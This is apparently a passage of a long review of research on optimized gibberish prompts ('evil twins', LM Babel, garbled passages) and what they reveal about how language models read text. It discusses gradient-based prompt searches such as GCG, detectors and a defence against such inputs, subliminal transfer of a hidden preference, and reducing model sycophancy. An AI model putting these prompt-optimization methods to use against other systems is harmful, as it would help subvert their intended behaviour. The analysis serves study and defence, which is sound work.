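One prompt for Pythia-1.4B contains "Magazine" and ends in "finaleuntil Lisa put", and the model continues with "the finishing touches on the cover." Because "put the finishing touches on" is a common phrase, "put" largely explains the next few words. "Finale" and "Magazine" may account for "finishing" and "cover". The names "Scott" and "Brock" at the start of the prompt were not needed.

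This kind of join is typical. The team looked up pairs of neighbouring tokens in the Pile, the Pythia models' training text. Most pairs inside the gibberish prompts never occur there, but the pair formed by the prompt's last token and the continuation's first is about as common as a typical pair in natural text.

On Pythia-1.4B, 11.1 percent of the prompts ended in the same token as the original Wikipedia fragment, although the search used only the continuation. About 2.3 percent of the other tokens that survived deletion appeared anywhere in the fragment, compared with 0.7 percent of spare tokens.

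### Key tokens and filler tokens

The team ran the replacement test on the shortened prompts, which no longer contained spare tokens. They replaced each token with each of the 10,000 most common tokens in the training text and counted the substitutes that left the continuation exactly the same. Half of the tokens had 15 or fewer such substitutes, but the mean was 303, so the more replaceable half must have averaged about 590 or more.

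Rakotonirina and colleagues distinguish two kinds of token by what can replace them without changing the output. A key token has only a few substitutes, and these tend to be related in meaning. A filler token has many unrelated substitutes, but deleting it still changes the output. For example, a prompt ending in "unbelievable deep intuitive" produces "understanding of the human condition," and still does when "lands" replaces "unbelievable."

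A model can need a token in a certain place without needing a particular one, which may be partly because of position. Deleting a token moves everything before it one place closer to the end and brings its two neighbours together, while replacing it does neither. Some fillers may also convey a general category. The tokens that most often appear in large sets of substitutes are word fragments, numbers and common names. Rakotonirina and colleagues suspect that a number can indicate a quantity or date when the exact value is unimportant, and that "Moore", "Brown" and "Smith" are interchangeable as typical surnames.

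Even fillers can't be replaced with just any token, since 590 substitutes are only 6 percent of the tokens tested. Averaged over all positions, a random replacement would preserve the continuation about 3 percent of the time. Substitutes became rarer toward the end of the prompt, and the last token had almost none.

### One prompt, token by token

The prompt "crossesFootnote Several panels accidentally have feather 517 chant collectively" makes Pythia-6.9B write ", as if they were a single bird." The prompt appears to still have all ten of its original tokens, which would mean that every token was needed.

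| Token | Evidence or likely role |
|---|---|
| crosses | No obvious connection with the continuation |
| Footnote | Perhaps a sign of reference text, such as Wikipedia |
| Several | Probably a filler, since "Accordingly" works equally well |
| panels | Perhaps a plural subject for "they" |
| accidentally | No obvious connection |
| have | A plural verb, which fits "they were" |
| feather | Supplies the topic, since "bands" in its place turns "bird" into "band" |
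| 517 | Possibly a filler, as many numbers are |
| chant | Perhaps related to birdsong, or to people acting together |
| collectively | Leads naturally into "as if they were a single" |

Only the entries for "Several" and "feather" are based on replacements that the paper shows for this prompt. The entry for "collectively" fits the general finding about last tokens, and the others are guesses. People can easily think of a connection for almost any word once they know the continuation, so annotations like these need testing before they count as explanations.

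### Changing one word of the answer

Replacing "feather" with "bands" changed only one word of the continuation. Something similar happened with a prompt that contains "Phoenix" and ends in "effectively". Pythia-6.9B continues it with "making it the largest city in Arizona." Replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto" changes the last word to "Canada". Neither "Arizona" nor "Canada" is in the prompt, so the model must have combined the city's name with what it had learned about the city's location. The other tokens still led to a statement about size.

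Linguists call a language compositional when the meaning of a whole depends on the meanings of its parts. To look for compositionality in gibberish prompts, the team selected the token replacements that changed exactly one word of the continuation, then compared meanings using fastText word vectors. On Pythia-6.9B, the original token was closer to the continuation's new word than to its old one in 48 percent of cases, and the replacement token was closer to the new word in 59 percent. On Pythia-1.4B, the figures were 37 and 55 percent. If the replacement's meaning had no influence, the two figures for each model should be about equal.

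This is good evidence of a fairly weak tendency. In 41 percent of cases on the larger model, the replacement was no closer to the word it introduced than to the one it displaced. Replacements that changed exactly one word were also rare, at only about 3 percent on Pythia-1.4B, and most of the others changed much more.

The larger changes sometimes make sense too. The prompt "stylish 1876 painting escaped creditors Anne decides" produces "to sell it to pay off her debts." When the team replaced "creditors" with a pair of empty parentheses, the model no longer mentioned debts and wrote that she would take a break from work and go for a walk. But the debts also disappeared when the team kept "creditors" and replaced "Anne" with "Im". In that version, the painting went to a wealthy collector. The tokens evidently affect one another in ways that their separate meanings wouldn't predict.

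### Shuffling

The order of the tokens before the last one clearly matters in a gibberish prompt. Rakotonirina and colleagues had expected it to matter little, as it would if the prompt were a set of keywords followed by a well-chosen last token. They shuffled each prompt ten times and compared the new continuations with the original. On Pythia-6.9B, the average BLEU score was 0.03 when they shuffled every token and 0.06 when they left the last one in place. Both scores are close to zero, although keeping the last token in place helped more than keeping another token chosen at random.

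The team suggests that the prompts contain short sequences that belong together, such as the fragments of a single word. They looked at pairs of neighbouring tokens that occur together in the training text in at least one order. In 60.5 percent of these pairs, the prompt used the more common order, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. That is a weak preference to explain such a complete breakdown. The search also chose every token for its effect in one specific position, which could make the prompt depend on its order even without any such sequences.

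### The same tests on natural prompts

Rakotonirina and colleagues then applied the tests to the original Wikipedia fragments. More than 99.5 percent had tokens that could be deleted, and the fragments lost 23.8 of their 39.0 tokens on average, or 61 percent. The deleted words were often modifiers, but many fragments became telegraphic text or lists. Again, the last token was the hardest to delete, and some of the remaining tokens had a few related substitutes while others had many unrelated ones. Shuffling was just as destructive, with BLEU scores of 0.02 when all tokens were shuffled and 0.03 when the last one stayed in place.

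This control is the strongest reason to think that gibberish prompts work through the model's ordinary handling of text. Every feature the tests found in gibberish also appeared in human-written sentences, including features that look like signs of a trick in a strange string.

The figures of 61 and 19 percent don't show that natural text is three times as redundant, because the natural fragments were about four times as long, and long passages usually repeat information about their topic. After deletion, the natural fragments still had about 15 tokens, compared with about eight for the gibberish. This makes sense because the search that produced the gibberish could choose any token in the vocabulary, while deletion can only keep tokens that are already there. Length doesn't fully explain the difference, since 95 percent of the natural fragments also had spare tokens among their last ten.

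The deletion test is a simple prompt search, much like the method Wang and colleagues used to prune worked examples. The control therefore also shows how a series of changes that don't affect the model's output can turn readable text into near-gibberish.

### One dominant token

In their 2025 study of optimized prompts, Melamed and colleagues measured the effect of each token with KL divergence instead of an exact match. The influence score of token i compares the full prompt p with the same prompt after the deletion of that token:

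sᵢ = KL(p ‖ p without token i)

They calculated these scores for evil twins on 17 open models and on a small model of their own, trained on simple children's stories. The small model's vocabulary consisted of 46,137 whole words and punctuation marks, which made its gibberish easier to examine. The table shows the three most influential tokens in each of two natural prompts and their twins, with scores in nats. The first pair comes from the story model and the second from Pythia-1.4B.

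| Prompt | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass." | final full stop, 14.80 | Tom, 7.65 | played, 2.13 |
| Its twin, which begins "Bee Squeak Dickie paw" | final full stop, 16.23 | Bee, 2.75 | dancers, 0.74 |
| "Construct a web address for a book recommendation website." | final full stop, 4.00 | Construct, 2.04 | book, 1.74 |
| Its twin, which includes "gateway URL" | final "?).", 3.68 | URL, 2.65 | ":**", 0.77 |

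Deleting the full stop from the first twin makes a typical continuation about 11 million times less probable, while deleting "dancers" roughly halves its probability. The full stop probably matters more because, without it, the model continues the same sentence instead of starting a new one. If so, the most influential token carries little information about the prompt's subject, and the content has to come from tokens with much lower scores.

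The examples also show that a readable word isn't necessarily an important one. "Tom" is the second most influential word in the original, but it scores lower than "dancers" in the first twin. In the other twin, "URL" means the same as "web address" and scores high. The low score for "Tom" doesn't prove that the model ignores it, because deletion can underrate a token if another one supplies the same information.

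Across the models, one token had far more influence than the rest. In base models, that token was usually punctuation, and nouns were the most common type at every lower rank. In chat models, nouns were the most common type at every rank. The difference may be due to the chat format, which normally adds text after the user's prompt, so the prompt's last token is no longer the last one the model processes before answering. Natural prompts depended on punctuation and nouns in a similar way.

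### Rare tokens

Melamed and colleagues had access to the training text of the story model and Pythia-1.4B, so they could count how often each token occurs in it. The tokens in evil twins were mostly rarer than those in natural prompts. Tokens were also more evenly distributed in the twins. Normalized entropy, which reaches 1 when every token is equally common, was 0.93 for Pythia's twins and 0.80 for its natural prompts. For the story model, the figures were 0.90 and 0.71.

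The team suggests that a model learns less about rare tokens, so they may give stronger signals during the search. A simpler explanation is that most tokens in any vocabulary are rare, so even a random choice would produce mostly rare ones. Comparing the twins with random strings would show whether the search picks rare tokens more often than chance would. The study also doesn't report whether the rare tokens are the influential ones, and both "Tom" and the full stop are very common in children's stories.

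### What Babel prompts are made of

Cherepanova and Zou found that, on average, only about two of the 20 tokens in an LM Babel prompt also appeared in its target text. Prompts that shared more tokens with their target weren't significantly more likely to succeed.

Many of the other tokens indicate the target's source. Prompts for Wikipedia sentences often include "wiki", "ipedia" or "Wikipedia", although none of these appears in the targets, and prompts for headlines sometimes include "news" or "title". These tokens probably make the style of an encyclopedia or newspaper more likely, so the other tokens have less to specify. A person could also infer the source from them, but would have to notice them among fragments of code and German.

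Counting only exact token matches understates the overlap between a prompt and its target. The prompt for a sentence about the Ukrainian rower Tetiana Ustiuzhanina contains "rowimming", "tetiana" and "compet". These are clearly related to the sentence, but a count that doesn't allow for differences in capitalization or for word fragments would miss some of them.

Cherepanova and Zou also looked for structure in the order of the tokens. They measured what they describe as conditional entropy, the average uncertainty about a token given the previous one. It was 13.35 for random strings, 13.08 for Babel prompts and 12.06 for natural prompts, so by this measure Babel prompts are about a fifth of the way from random to natural.

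These values look too high for conditional entropy. The 800 prompts for one model contain only 16,000 tokens, so most random tokens would occur once, and the estimated uncertainty about what follows them would be close to zero. The values fit the entropy of the token pairs much better. The researchers took samples of 70 percent of the prompts, or about 11,000 pairs. If every pair were different, the entropy would be log₂ 11,000, or 13.4 bits, almost exactly the value for random strings. The lower value for Babel would then mean that some pairs recur, perhaps fragments of code such as "={". The prompts still differ from random strings, but the lower value isn't good evidence that each token helps to predict the next.

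### How easily Babel prompts break

Cherepanova and Zou took successful prompts and removed, replaced or rearranged tokens at random. Removing or replacing a single token made more than 70 percent of the prompts fail, and doing either to two or more tokens made over 90 percent fail. Rearranging tokens caused slightly fewer failures, but moving four or more still made over 95 percent fail.

The deletion test on Pythia-6.9B suggests a similar rate. If about 19 percent of tokens are unnecessary, removing one at random should break roughly 81 percent of prompts. The comparison is rough because the models and prompt lengths differ, but it suggests that Babel prompts aren't unusually fragile for gibberish.

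Removing all the punctuation made 97 percent of the prompts fail. Cherepanova and Zou tried this because the prompts for Llama 2 are full of punctuation, and they propose it as a simple defence against such inputs. The defence may well work, but the result doesn't show that punctuation matters more than other tokens. The prompt for the headline about Manchester Airport, for example, contains four clusters of symbols, so stripping them out removes several tokens at once. Since changing any two tokens already breaks over 90 percent of prompts, 97 percent is about what one would expect from removing several of any kind. Removing the same number of words instead would show whether punctuation has a special role.

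### Why the evil-twin studies seem to disagree

The original evil-twin study appears to contradict the finding that many prompts contain tokens they don't need. In 2024, Melamed and colleagues tested whether only a few of a twin's tokens affect the model's output. They replaced tokens with the "unknown" token, a placeholder for text that the vocabulary can't represent. The replacements generally affected twins more than natural prompts. On Pythia, Vicuna and Phi-2, very few replacements left a twin's output unchanged. The team concluded that twins depend on all of their tokens in a way that natural prompts don't.

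The two studies asked different questions of different prompts:

| | Melamed and colleagues | Rakotonirina and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Goal of the prompt | Match the probabilities of many answers | Produce one exact continuation |
| Change to the prompt | One fixed placeholder | Deletion, then 10,000 possible replacements |
| Positions tested | First six | All |
| Measure of the effect | KL divergence | Exact match or BLEU |

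Much of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of measure, because a token that seems unnecessary in an exact-match test can still have a large effect on KL divergence. Suppose a model gives three possible next tokens probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, and replacing a prompt token changes these to 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25. The first token is still the most probable, so the continuation stays the same and an exact-match test detects no effect. The KL divergence, however, is about 0.08 nats. Over 50 tokens with the same shift, the total would be about 4 nats, and a typical answer would be more than 50 times less probable after the replacement.

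The result also depends on which replacement is used. A random common token preserves the continuation only about 3 percent of the time, even though half of the tokens in the shortened prompts have more than 15 substitutes that do. A test with a single placeholder would almost always miss those substitutes and make every token look essential. The placeholder may also be disruptive because it seldom appears in training data, but that would affect natural prompts too and can't explain why the twins were disrupted more.

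In the 2024 study, the Phi-2 twins came from warm starts, so they probably contain longer readable phrases, which a placeholder in the middle would interrupt. But the Pythia twins came from arbitrary starts and were also highly sensitive, so warm starts can't be the main reason for the result.

The 2025 study also used KL divergence, this time after deleting tokens, and found that most tokens have little influence compared with the top one. This fits both earlier results if those tokens still have some influence. In the examples, even the third most influential token of a twin scored about 0.7 nats, which is small compared with 16 but enough to halve the probability of a typical answer.

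The 2024 study also compared how much twins and natural prompts depend on word order. For each of 100 pairs, the team shuffled both prompts many times and recorded which prompt's effect on the model usually changed more.

| Model | Start of the search | Pairs in which the natural prompt was more sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, seven sizes | Arbitrary | 100% |
| Phi-2 | Warm | 97% |
| Gemma 2B | Arbitrary | 63% |
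| Gemma 2B | Warm | 84% |
| Vicuna-7B | Arbitrary | 52% |
| Vicuna-7B | Warm | 39% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Warm | 25% |

On Pythia, shuffling nearly always changed the natural prompt more, while on Mistral it changed the twin more in three-quarters of the pairs. The starting point doesn't explain this difference, because a warm start lowered the figure for Vicuna but raised it for Gemma. The effect of model family is also hard to separate from that of prompt type, because Pythia received ordinary sentences to continue and Mistral received requests to answer.

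Chat training may be part of the reason. A chat model can often understand a shuffled request, such as "soil aerate ways two name", and give much the same answer. Shuffling would then have little effect on the response to the natural prompt, so the twin would look more sensitive by comparison. Pythia and Phi-2 have no chat training and only continue the text, so shuffling a natural sentence changes what they write next. Gemma fits this explanation less well because the tested version was a chat model.

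These percentages only compare each twin with its natural counterpart, so they don't measure how badly shuffling affects the twin itself. They are consistent with the finding that shuffling ruins both kinds of prompt on Pythia. The BLEU scores there are 0.03 for gibberish and 0.02 for natural text, so almost nothing of either continuation remains, and the scores can't show which prompt depended more on its order.

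## What happens inside the model when it reads gibberish

A gibberish prompt and a natural one can lead to nearly the same output while producing quite different activity inside the model. Researchers have measured this in several ways, but many of the differences would arise between any two prompts made of different tokens, so these are weak evidence that models process gibberish in a separate way.

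Each layer of a language model updates the vector at every token position. Researchers call these vectors hidden states, and the individual numbers in them neurons or units. A probe is a simple classifier trained to recognise something from hidden states, such as whether a prompt is gibberish. Researchers can also project a hidden state from an earlier layer onto the vocabulary, by applying the step that normally turns the final hidden state into next-token scores. This gives a rough picture of what the model would predict if it stopped at that layer.

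### Different units for the same fact

In *Unnatural language processing*, Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023) compared how two small models, OPT-350m and OPT-1.3b, process three kinds of prompts for the same facts. In one task, the model had to name the continent a place is on. The human prompts were phrases such as "belongs to the continent of". The gibberish prompts came from AutoPrompt and had five tokens each, for example "Antarctica = sequelsStationrough". The third kind were soft prompts of five vectors each.

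| Measure | OPT-350m, human | OPT-350m, gibberish | OPT-1.3b, human | OPT-1.3b, gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.5% | 43.4% | 28.8% | 46.1% |
| Perplexity of the prompt | 600 | 40,900 | 400 | 30,300 |
| Share of attention values that make up 90% of attention | 34.4% | 30.0% | 30.8% | 28.7% |

The models concentrated their attention on slightly fewer tokens when the prompt was gibberish, but the larger model's results varied widely between prompts.

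The main evidence for separate routes comes from the units in each layer's feed-forward block, which earlier research had linked to stored knowledge. Kervadec and colleagues inserted different subjects, such as place names, into each prompt and counted a unit as active if its value was positive for more than 20 percent of them. They calculated the overlap between two prompts by dividing the number of units active for both by the number active for either. The overlap was 33 to 66 percent for prompts of the same kind and 13 to 26 percent for prompts of different kinds. Even prompts of different kinds can therefore share a good part of their active units. For example, two prompts that each activate 100 units and share 40 have an overlap of 40/160, or 25 percent.

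The gap may be smaller than it looks. The pseudocode in the paper also pairs each prompt with itself, which always gives complete overlap. With six to ten prompts per task, these self-pairs could make up a tenth to a sixth of the same-kind comparisons. If the published averages include them, removing them would lower the lowest same-kind figure from 33 percent to between 20 and 26 percent, which is within the range for prompts of different kinds.

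Another of the team's tests avoids this problem. They trained a linear classifier on the unit activations for some tasks and tested it on others, and it could tell the kinds of prompt apart at every layer. About 99.5 percent of its weights were zero, so it needed very few units.

The team also looked for units that were typical of one kind of prompt and rare in the others, and recorded which Wikipedia tokens activated them most. In the smaller model, units typical of human prompts responded to words such as "really" and "noticed", while units typical of gibberish responded to programming terms such as "iterator" and "json". Kervadec and colleagues tentatively concluded that only natural prompts use a truly linguistic circuit. But this conclusion is based on only four gibberish units in each model, and in the larger model those units also responded to ordinary words such as "early" and "capital".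 Since AutoPrompt's output is full of odd fragments, units that respond to them should be active whether or not they help the model find the continent. The team only chose units where small changes would noticeably affect the output, but they didn't switch any off to see whether the answer changed.

The effect depends on what a model has learned. The same search, run on three untrained copies of OPT-1.3b, produced gibberish prompts that scored 0 percent in nearly all cases. The search therefore can't get facts out of the architecture alone, and whatever mechanism the gibberish relies on must come from training on ordinary text.

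### Telling the two kinds apart

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that two different prompts almost surely give the last token different hidden states. Random initialization followed by ordinary training has zero probability of producing weights that allow an exact match. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) extends the result to the model's output probabilities, so no evil twin can match its original perfectly. Since some difference is expected, the important questions are what it consists of and whether it affects the answer.

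Melamed and colleagues (2025) trained probes on 17 open models with up to 3 billion parameters to distinguish evil twins from the original prompts. At each layer, they took the last token's hidden state and ranked its neurons by how much their average values differed between the two kinds of prompt. Probes that used only the top few neurons were highly accurate. As a check, the team trained probes to separate one set of natural prompts from another, and these did little better than chance.

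The successful probes may only be recognising how prompts end. They use only the last token's state, and the two kinds of prompt often end differently. A natural prompt usually ends in a full stop or a question mark, while one of the Pythia twins ends in a dollar sign, a bracket and a comma. Testing the probes on pairs that share their last token would rule this out.

In another of the team's checks, probes that had to separate natural prompts from randomly generated ones also performed near chance. This is puzzling because random strings should be at least as unusual for a model as evil twins are. Until this is explained, it is hard to tell whether the probes respond to something specific to optimized prompts. They could still help flag suspicious prompts before the model has finished processing them, as Melamed and colleagues suggest, because it matters little for that purpose which difference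 a probe detects.

### Switching the neurons off

A probe can find a neuron whose activity differs between the two kinds of prompt but doesn't contribute to the model's answer. To test whether the most distinctive neurons contribute, Melamed and colleagues set them to zero, one layer at a time, and measured how much the model's ten most probable next tokens changed. They expected a larger change for gibberish, because it is more sensitive to changes in its tokens. In most layers, the predictions changed about equally for both kinds of prompt, and much more than when the team disabled random neurons. The first and last layers had a more pronounced effect only in some models.

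The result counts against the simple explanation that gibberish prompts depend on their own set of neurons. If they did, disabling those neurons should have made the gibberish stop working while leaving natural prompts unaffected. The model could still process the two kinds of prompt separately, through neurons that the ranking missed or through small contributions from many neurons.

The ranking also favours neurons with large values. Suppose one neuron averages 50 for natural prompts and 40 for gibberish, while another averages 1 and 0. The first ranks higher because its difference is larger, even if the second separates the two kinds more reliably. Setting the first to zero is a drastic change for any prompt, which could explain why both kinds became less effective. Replacing each neuron's value with its average for the other kind of prompt would be a gentler and more specific test.

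### How the predictions develop

Melamed and colleagues also projected the last token's hidden state onto the vocabulary at every layer and computed the KL divergence between each natural prompt and its twin. In chat models, the pairs started out similar, gradually diverged in the middle layers and converged sharply in the last few. In base models, the pairs tended to differ more, starting in the early layers, but also converged near the end.

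The new finding is how late the match appears, since the search had selected the twins for their matching output. The late match may mean that the model processes the two prompts differently until its last layers. Alternatively, the prediction for a natural prompt may not form until then either, which would leave little for the twin to match earlier. Projection is also less reliable in the middle layers, because training never required their hidden states to work as predictions.

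The similar start in chat models may just reflect the tokens that the chat format adds after every prompt. If the team measured the last of these, both prompts in a pair had the same token at that position, and the early layers would have added little information from the rest of the prompt. In a base model, the last token belongs to the prompt itself and often differs within a pair, which would explain the early gap. Two natural paraphrases might well produce the same curves, so only a clear difference between paraphrases and twins would suggest an effect specific to gibberish.

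### Clusters on a map

Cherepanova and Zou compared LM Babel prompts with natural and random ones by plotting the last token's final hidden state in Llama 2 7B. They used UMAP, which reduces long vectors to points on a flat map and is designed to keep neighbours close together. The three kinds of prompt formed separate clusters, which the researchers took as a sign that Babel prompts have structure that random strings lack.

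A UMAP plot can show that groups are distinct, but the sizes of the clusters and the distances between them mean little, so the plot doesn't show whether Babel is closer to natural language or to noise. The natural prompts were also unusually uniform, since each paired a given sentence with the same instruction to repeat it. They would probably have formed their own cluster even among other natural prompts.

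The maps use the final hidden state, which leads directly to the next token. That token tends to differ between the three kinds of prompt, because the reply starts with the target sentence for Babel, a complaint for random strings and perhaps "Sure!" for a natural request. The clusters may therefore largely reflect a difference already visible in the replies. Maps of earlier layers would show more about how the model arrives at those replies.

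### Finding and reordering the original words

Duan and colleagues propose that a model reads their garbled passages by picking out the original words, ignoring the noise and working out how the words fit together. To test whether the model picks out the original words, they deleted each token of the garbled arithmetic problems in turn and measured how far the final hidden state of Llama-3-8B moved. Tokens from the original problem mostly had a larger effect than the others. This is good evidence that the surviving words carry much of the content, and it fits the models' ability to answer many questions even from shuffled text.

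The evidence that the model reorders the words is weaker. The team projected intermediate hidden states onto the vocabulary to see which words scored highest. One natural sentence was "Ruiz receives a monthly salary of $500." With the noise removed, its garbled version read "a monthly $500 salary Ruiz receives", and the projection gave "a monthly $500 a salary a Ruiz a receives a receives a salary". Most of that output repeats the garbled order with "a" inserted between words. Only the end, "receives a salary", restores part of the original, and a model that was only predicting what comes after "Ruiz receives" would probably produce the same phrase. The example therefore shows the model connecting the words sensibly, but not that it has rebuilt the sentence.

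Duan and colleagues also looked for grammar in the hidden states. They trained a probe on ordinary English to predict how many grammatical links separate any two words, and these distances are enough to draw a tree of the sentence. For the garbled sentence about EcoGardens, the probe produced a tree with one branch that can be roughly read as saying the company proceeded with an initiative that launched a sustainable pack. This is a single example, and the researchers chose the branch. Such a probe draws a tree for any input, so judging how often a sensible branch appears by chance would require trees for randomly shuffled sentences.

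The researchers claim that the model makes sense of a garbled passage mainly once a related question arrives. They followed the passage with a plain-English question, one token at a time, and compared the hidden states with those for the natural passage followed by the same question. In the three examples they plot, the states became much more similar when the words related to the question appeared.

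The claim is plausible, because a question about a salary indicates which of the scattered words matter. But in these models, a token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it, so a later question can't change the passage's states. The growing similarity must come from the question's tokens, which are identical in both versions and would make the states more alike whatever the passage contained. Comparing the natural passage with an unrelated one, each followed by the same question, would show how much of the similarity comes from understanding the garbled text.

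### Prompts that target an internal direction

All these studies start with a prompt that produces a certain output and then look inside the model. Researchers can also search for a prompt that produces a certain internal state. Saini, Tang and Liu (2026) did this in *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent* to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever opinion the user has stated.

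They first averaged the hidden states at one layer over examples with sycophantic answers, did the same for examples without them, and subtracted one average from the other. The result, v, is a direction associated with sycophancy. They then searched for eight-token prompts that, when added to a question, gave the last token a hidden state e pointing away from v:

score = −(e · v) / ‖e‖

The product e · v is positive when the two vectors point in similar directions, and dividing by the length of e prevents the search from improving the score just by making the state larger. If v is (1, 0), a state of (3, 4) scores −0.6 and a state of (−3, 4) scores 0.6. The search algorithm comes from *Fluent dreaming for language models* and extends GCG by keeping a range of prompts that balance fluency and effect differently. In a second version, the team built the direction from the 20 internal features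 whose activity differed most between the two sets of examples.

The table shows how often each model preferred the sycophantic answer. A score of 50 percent means no overall tendency to agree or disagree.

| Added prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.5% | 86.0% | 82.0% |
| Hand-written instruction | 70.5% | 72.0% | 80.0% |
| GCG, aimed at the answers | 55.8% | 73.5% | 58.7% |
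| Aimed at the direction | 49.9% | 50.6% | 62.7% |
| Aimed at the features | 49.8% | 50.0% | 70.7% |
| Aimed at a random direction | 74.1% | 84.6% | 81.5% |

The last row is a control. Prompts aimed at a random direction made little difference to sycophancy, so an optimized string reduces it only if the target direction is related to the behaviour.

However, a model that ignored the question and guessed would also score 50 percent. Saini and colleagues found that some of their prompts worked through a shortcut. The sycophantic answer was often labeled "(A)", and a prompt containing a stray "b" made the model more likely to choose the other answer, because models tend to repeat tokens from their context. Such a prompt lowers the score without making the model less inclined to agree with people. Other prompts, mostly those aimed at features, had a more meaningful effect, making words such as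 "However" and "But" more likely and "Yes" and "Agree" less likely.

The most effective prompts were often incoherent, but the search could also start from a readable sentence. "Let's think critically and disagree if necessary" left the score at 69.2 percent. The search turned it into "think twice and ask if necessary. Yet", which lowered the score to 56.3 percent. The new prompt still makes some sense to a person, and its last word would naturally introduce an objection.

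The team also compared their prompts with a common alternative, which adds a vector directly to the hidden states. The vector raised the number of active features from about 50 per token to more than 150, while the prompts aimed at features kept it at 50 to 60. By this measure, even a gibberish prompt can change a model's behaviour while keeping its internal activity at a fairly normal level.

Work on single features suggests that they respond to much the same content in gibberish as in ordinary text. Cardoso and colleagues collected ratings for GCG prompts and found a correlation of 0.645 between activation and recognisable patterns. When a prompt activated a feature more strongly than any example from a large text collection, the pattern was nearly always recognisable. The team could also combine features, such as one for the Marvel films and one for words like "bit" and "little". *ContextBench*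 (2025) provides standard tests for this kind of search, with fluent text as an additional goal.

### The same output without the same preference

Hu and colleagues directly tested whether gibberish that elicits the same output as a meaningful prompt also reproduces the state behind that output. They used the system prompt, the standing instructions before a conversation, to tell Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that it loved a certain animal, such as cats, and then had it continue sequences of numbers. Earlier research had shown that another copy of a model can acquire such a preference by training only on the numbers, which never mention the animal. Instead of training a copy, Hu and colleagues searched for a system prompt that would make the numbers as probable as possible, then asked the model about its favourite animal with that prompt in place.

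| System prompt | Loss on the numbers | Model names the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.410 | 98% |
| Qwen's default | 0.516 | 5% |
| GCG (gibberish) | 0.470 | 7% |
| GBDA (gibberish) | 0.452 | 9% |
| LARGO (readable) | 0.449 | 38% |
| SALVE (readable) | 0.437 | 88% |

GCG's gibberish closed about 43 percent of the gap in loss between the default prompt and the original, but hardly affected the model's favourite animal. GBDA, which searches through continuous vectors, fitted the numbers almost as well as LARGO, but its prompts produced a preference for cats far less often. These are averages over 20 runs, and LARGO's successful runs may have fitted the numbers better than its failed ones. Still, the gibberish seems to have made the numbers more likely without making the model prefer cats.

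The two readable methods first optimize a soft prompt and then ask the same model to state its system prompt. Hu and colleagues' method, SALVE, builds the reply sentence by sentence and keeps the versions that best fit the numbers. The result named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs, so the soft prompt must have contained the preference in a form the model could put into words.

Number sequences contain only a faint trace of the original instruction, so a search can easily improve its score through unrelated patterns. This is harder with an evil twin, which has to match whole answers about a subject. The same test would work for evil twins. Researchers could ask a model questions that the original prompt should influence but that the search didn't use, and see whether the twin changes the answers in the same way.

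## How human and model reading differ

Whether a gibberish prompt counts as meaningful to a model depends on the test used. Researchers use at least four tests, often without saying which, and a string can pass one and fail the others.

### Four tests of meaning

A nonsensical prompt passes the easiest test of meaning if it has the same effect as a meaningful prompt. Evil twins are optimized for this, using KL divergence as the score. But a string can produce the right output without producing the state that normally causes it. For example, one gibberish system prompt made a model more likely to produce number sequences originally shaped by a love of cats, but didn't make the model love cats.

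A harder test is whether a model can recover the message, either by restating it or by answering questions that the search never used. Another test is whether the parts of the string contribute systematically to its meaning, as when replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto" changed "Arizona" to "Canada". Some ordinary language fails this test. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas give the example of "kick the bucket", an idiom whose meaning nobody could work out from its words. The last test is whether the string keeps roughly the same meaning in other sentences, tasks and models.

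| Kind of gibberish | Same effect | Message recovered | Systematic parts | Stable across contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evil twins | Often, but loosely | Partly: 62 of 100 led GPT-4 to answer the original request | Weak tendency in closely related prompts | Many work on other models |
| LM Babel | Yes, when the search succeeds | Little evidence | A few source words, such as "wiki" | Little tested |
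| Garbled passages | Partly | Usually | Surviving words carry much of the content | Across several models and kinds of question |
| Prompts that raise task scores | Yes, on the chosen task | Usually no message to recover | Unclear | Often fail on other tasks or models |
| Words copied from pictures | Sometimes | No known message | Unclear | Poor for the bug phrase, better for the bird phrase |
| Words fused from several languages | Often | Yes, the intended subject | Yes, by design | Sometimes |

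The garbled passages and the fused words do best, and they also contain the most material from human languages.

### A private language

The most ambitious interpretation is that gibberish belongs to a language that models have developed and people can't read. The best-known claim of this kind is that DALL-E 2 has a "hidden vocabulary." Cherepanova and Zou use similar wording for text. They ask whether models understand "their own language" and describe their work as a study of non-human languages.

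The evidence mostly suggests that Babel prompts are not a language. A language needs words that its users can reuse with roughly the same meaning, but the search builds each Babel prompt for one target, and changing a single token usually stops the prompt from working. The tokens that recur across prompts, such as "wiki" and "news", come from human language and seem to keep their usual associations.

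Duan and colleagues found that training models on garbled arithmetic problems made them better at solving new ones. This is the best support for the idea that models have a private language, but the models may instead have learned only how the search damages text.

### Ordinary reading taken to an extreme

Rakotonirina and colleagues think gibberish prompts arise from the way language models process all text. They suggest that models may rely on a simplified version of language, in which some tokens have no specific grammatical role or meaning. A search that keeps whatever affects the output would then produce text that lacks much of what people need to read it. The main evidence is that deletion, replacement and shuffling had much the same effects on Wikipedia sentences as on gibberish.

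In 2023, three of the four researchers, Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni, tentatively argued that only natural prompts use a truly linguistic circuit, which seems to conflict with this later conclusion. Both could be true, because different tokens may activate different units even if the model combines them by the same general principles. But the later study didn't look inside the models, so it can't show that the processing is the same.

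The team also used only one search algorithm. They expect their conclusions to hold for others because all the algorithms they know of follow gradients in a similar way. RLPrompt, which their paper cites, is an exception because it needs only the outputs of the model that receives the prompt. Repeating the deletion and replacement tests on RLPrompt's prompts would help check whether the conclusions hold there too.

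### Features that people ignore

Duan and colleagues argue that garbled passages contain features that are useful to models but incomprehensible to people. They doubt that the passages exploit a glitch in any one model, because the passages also work on models that weren't used in the search. But many of the useful features are ordinary words, which people might notice too. Someone given a few minutes with the garbled starfish problem might well pick out "starfish", "arms" and the numbers.

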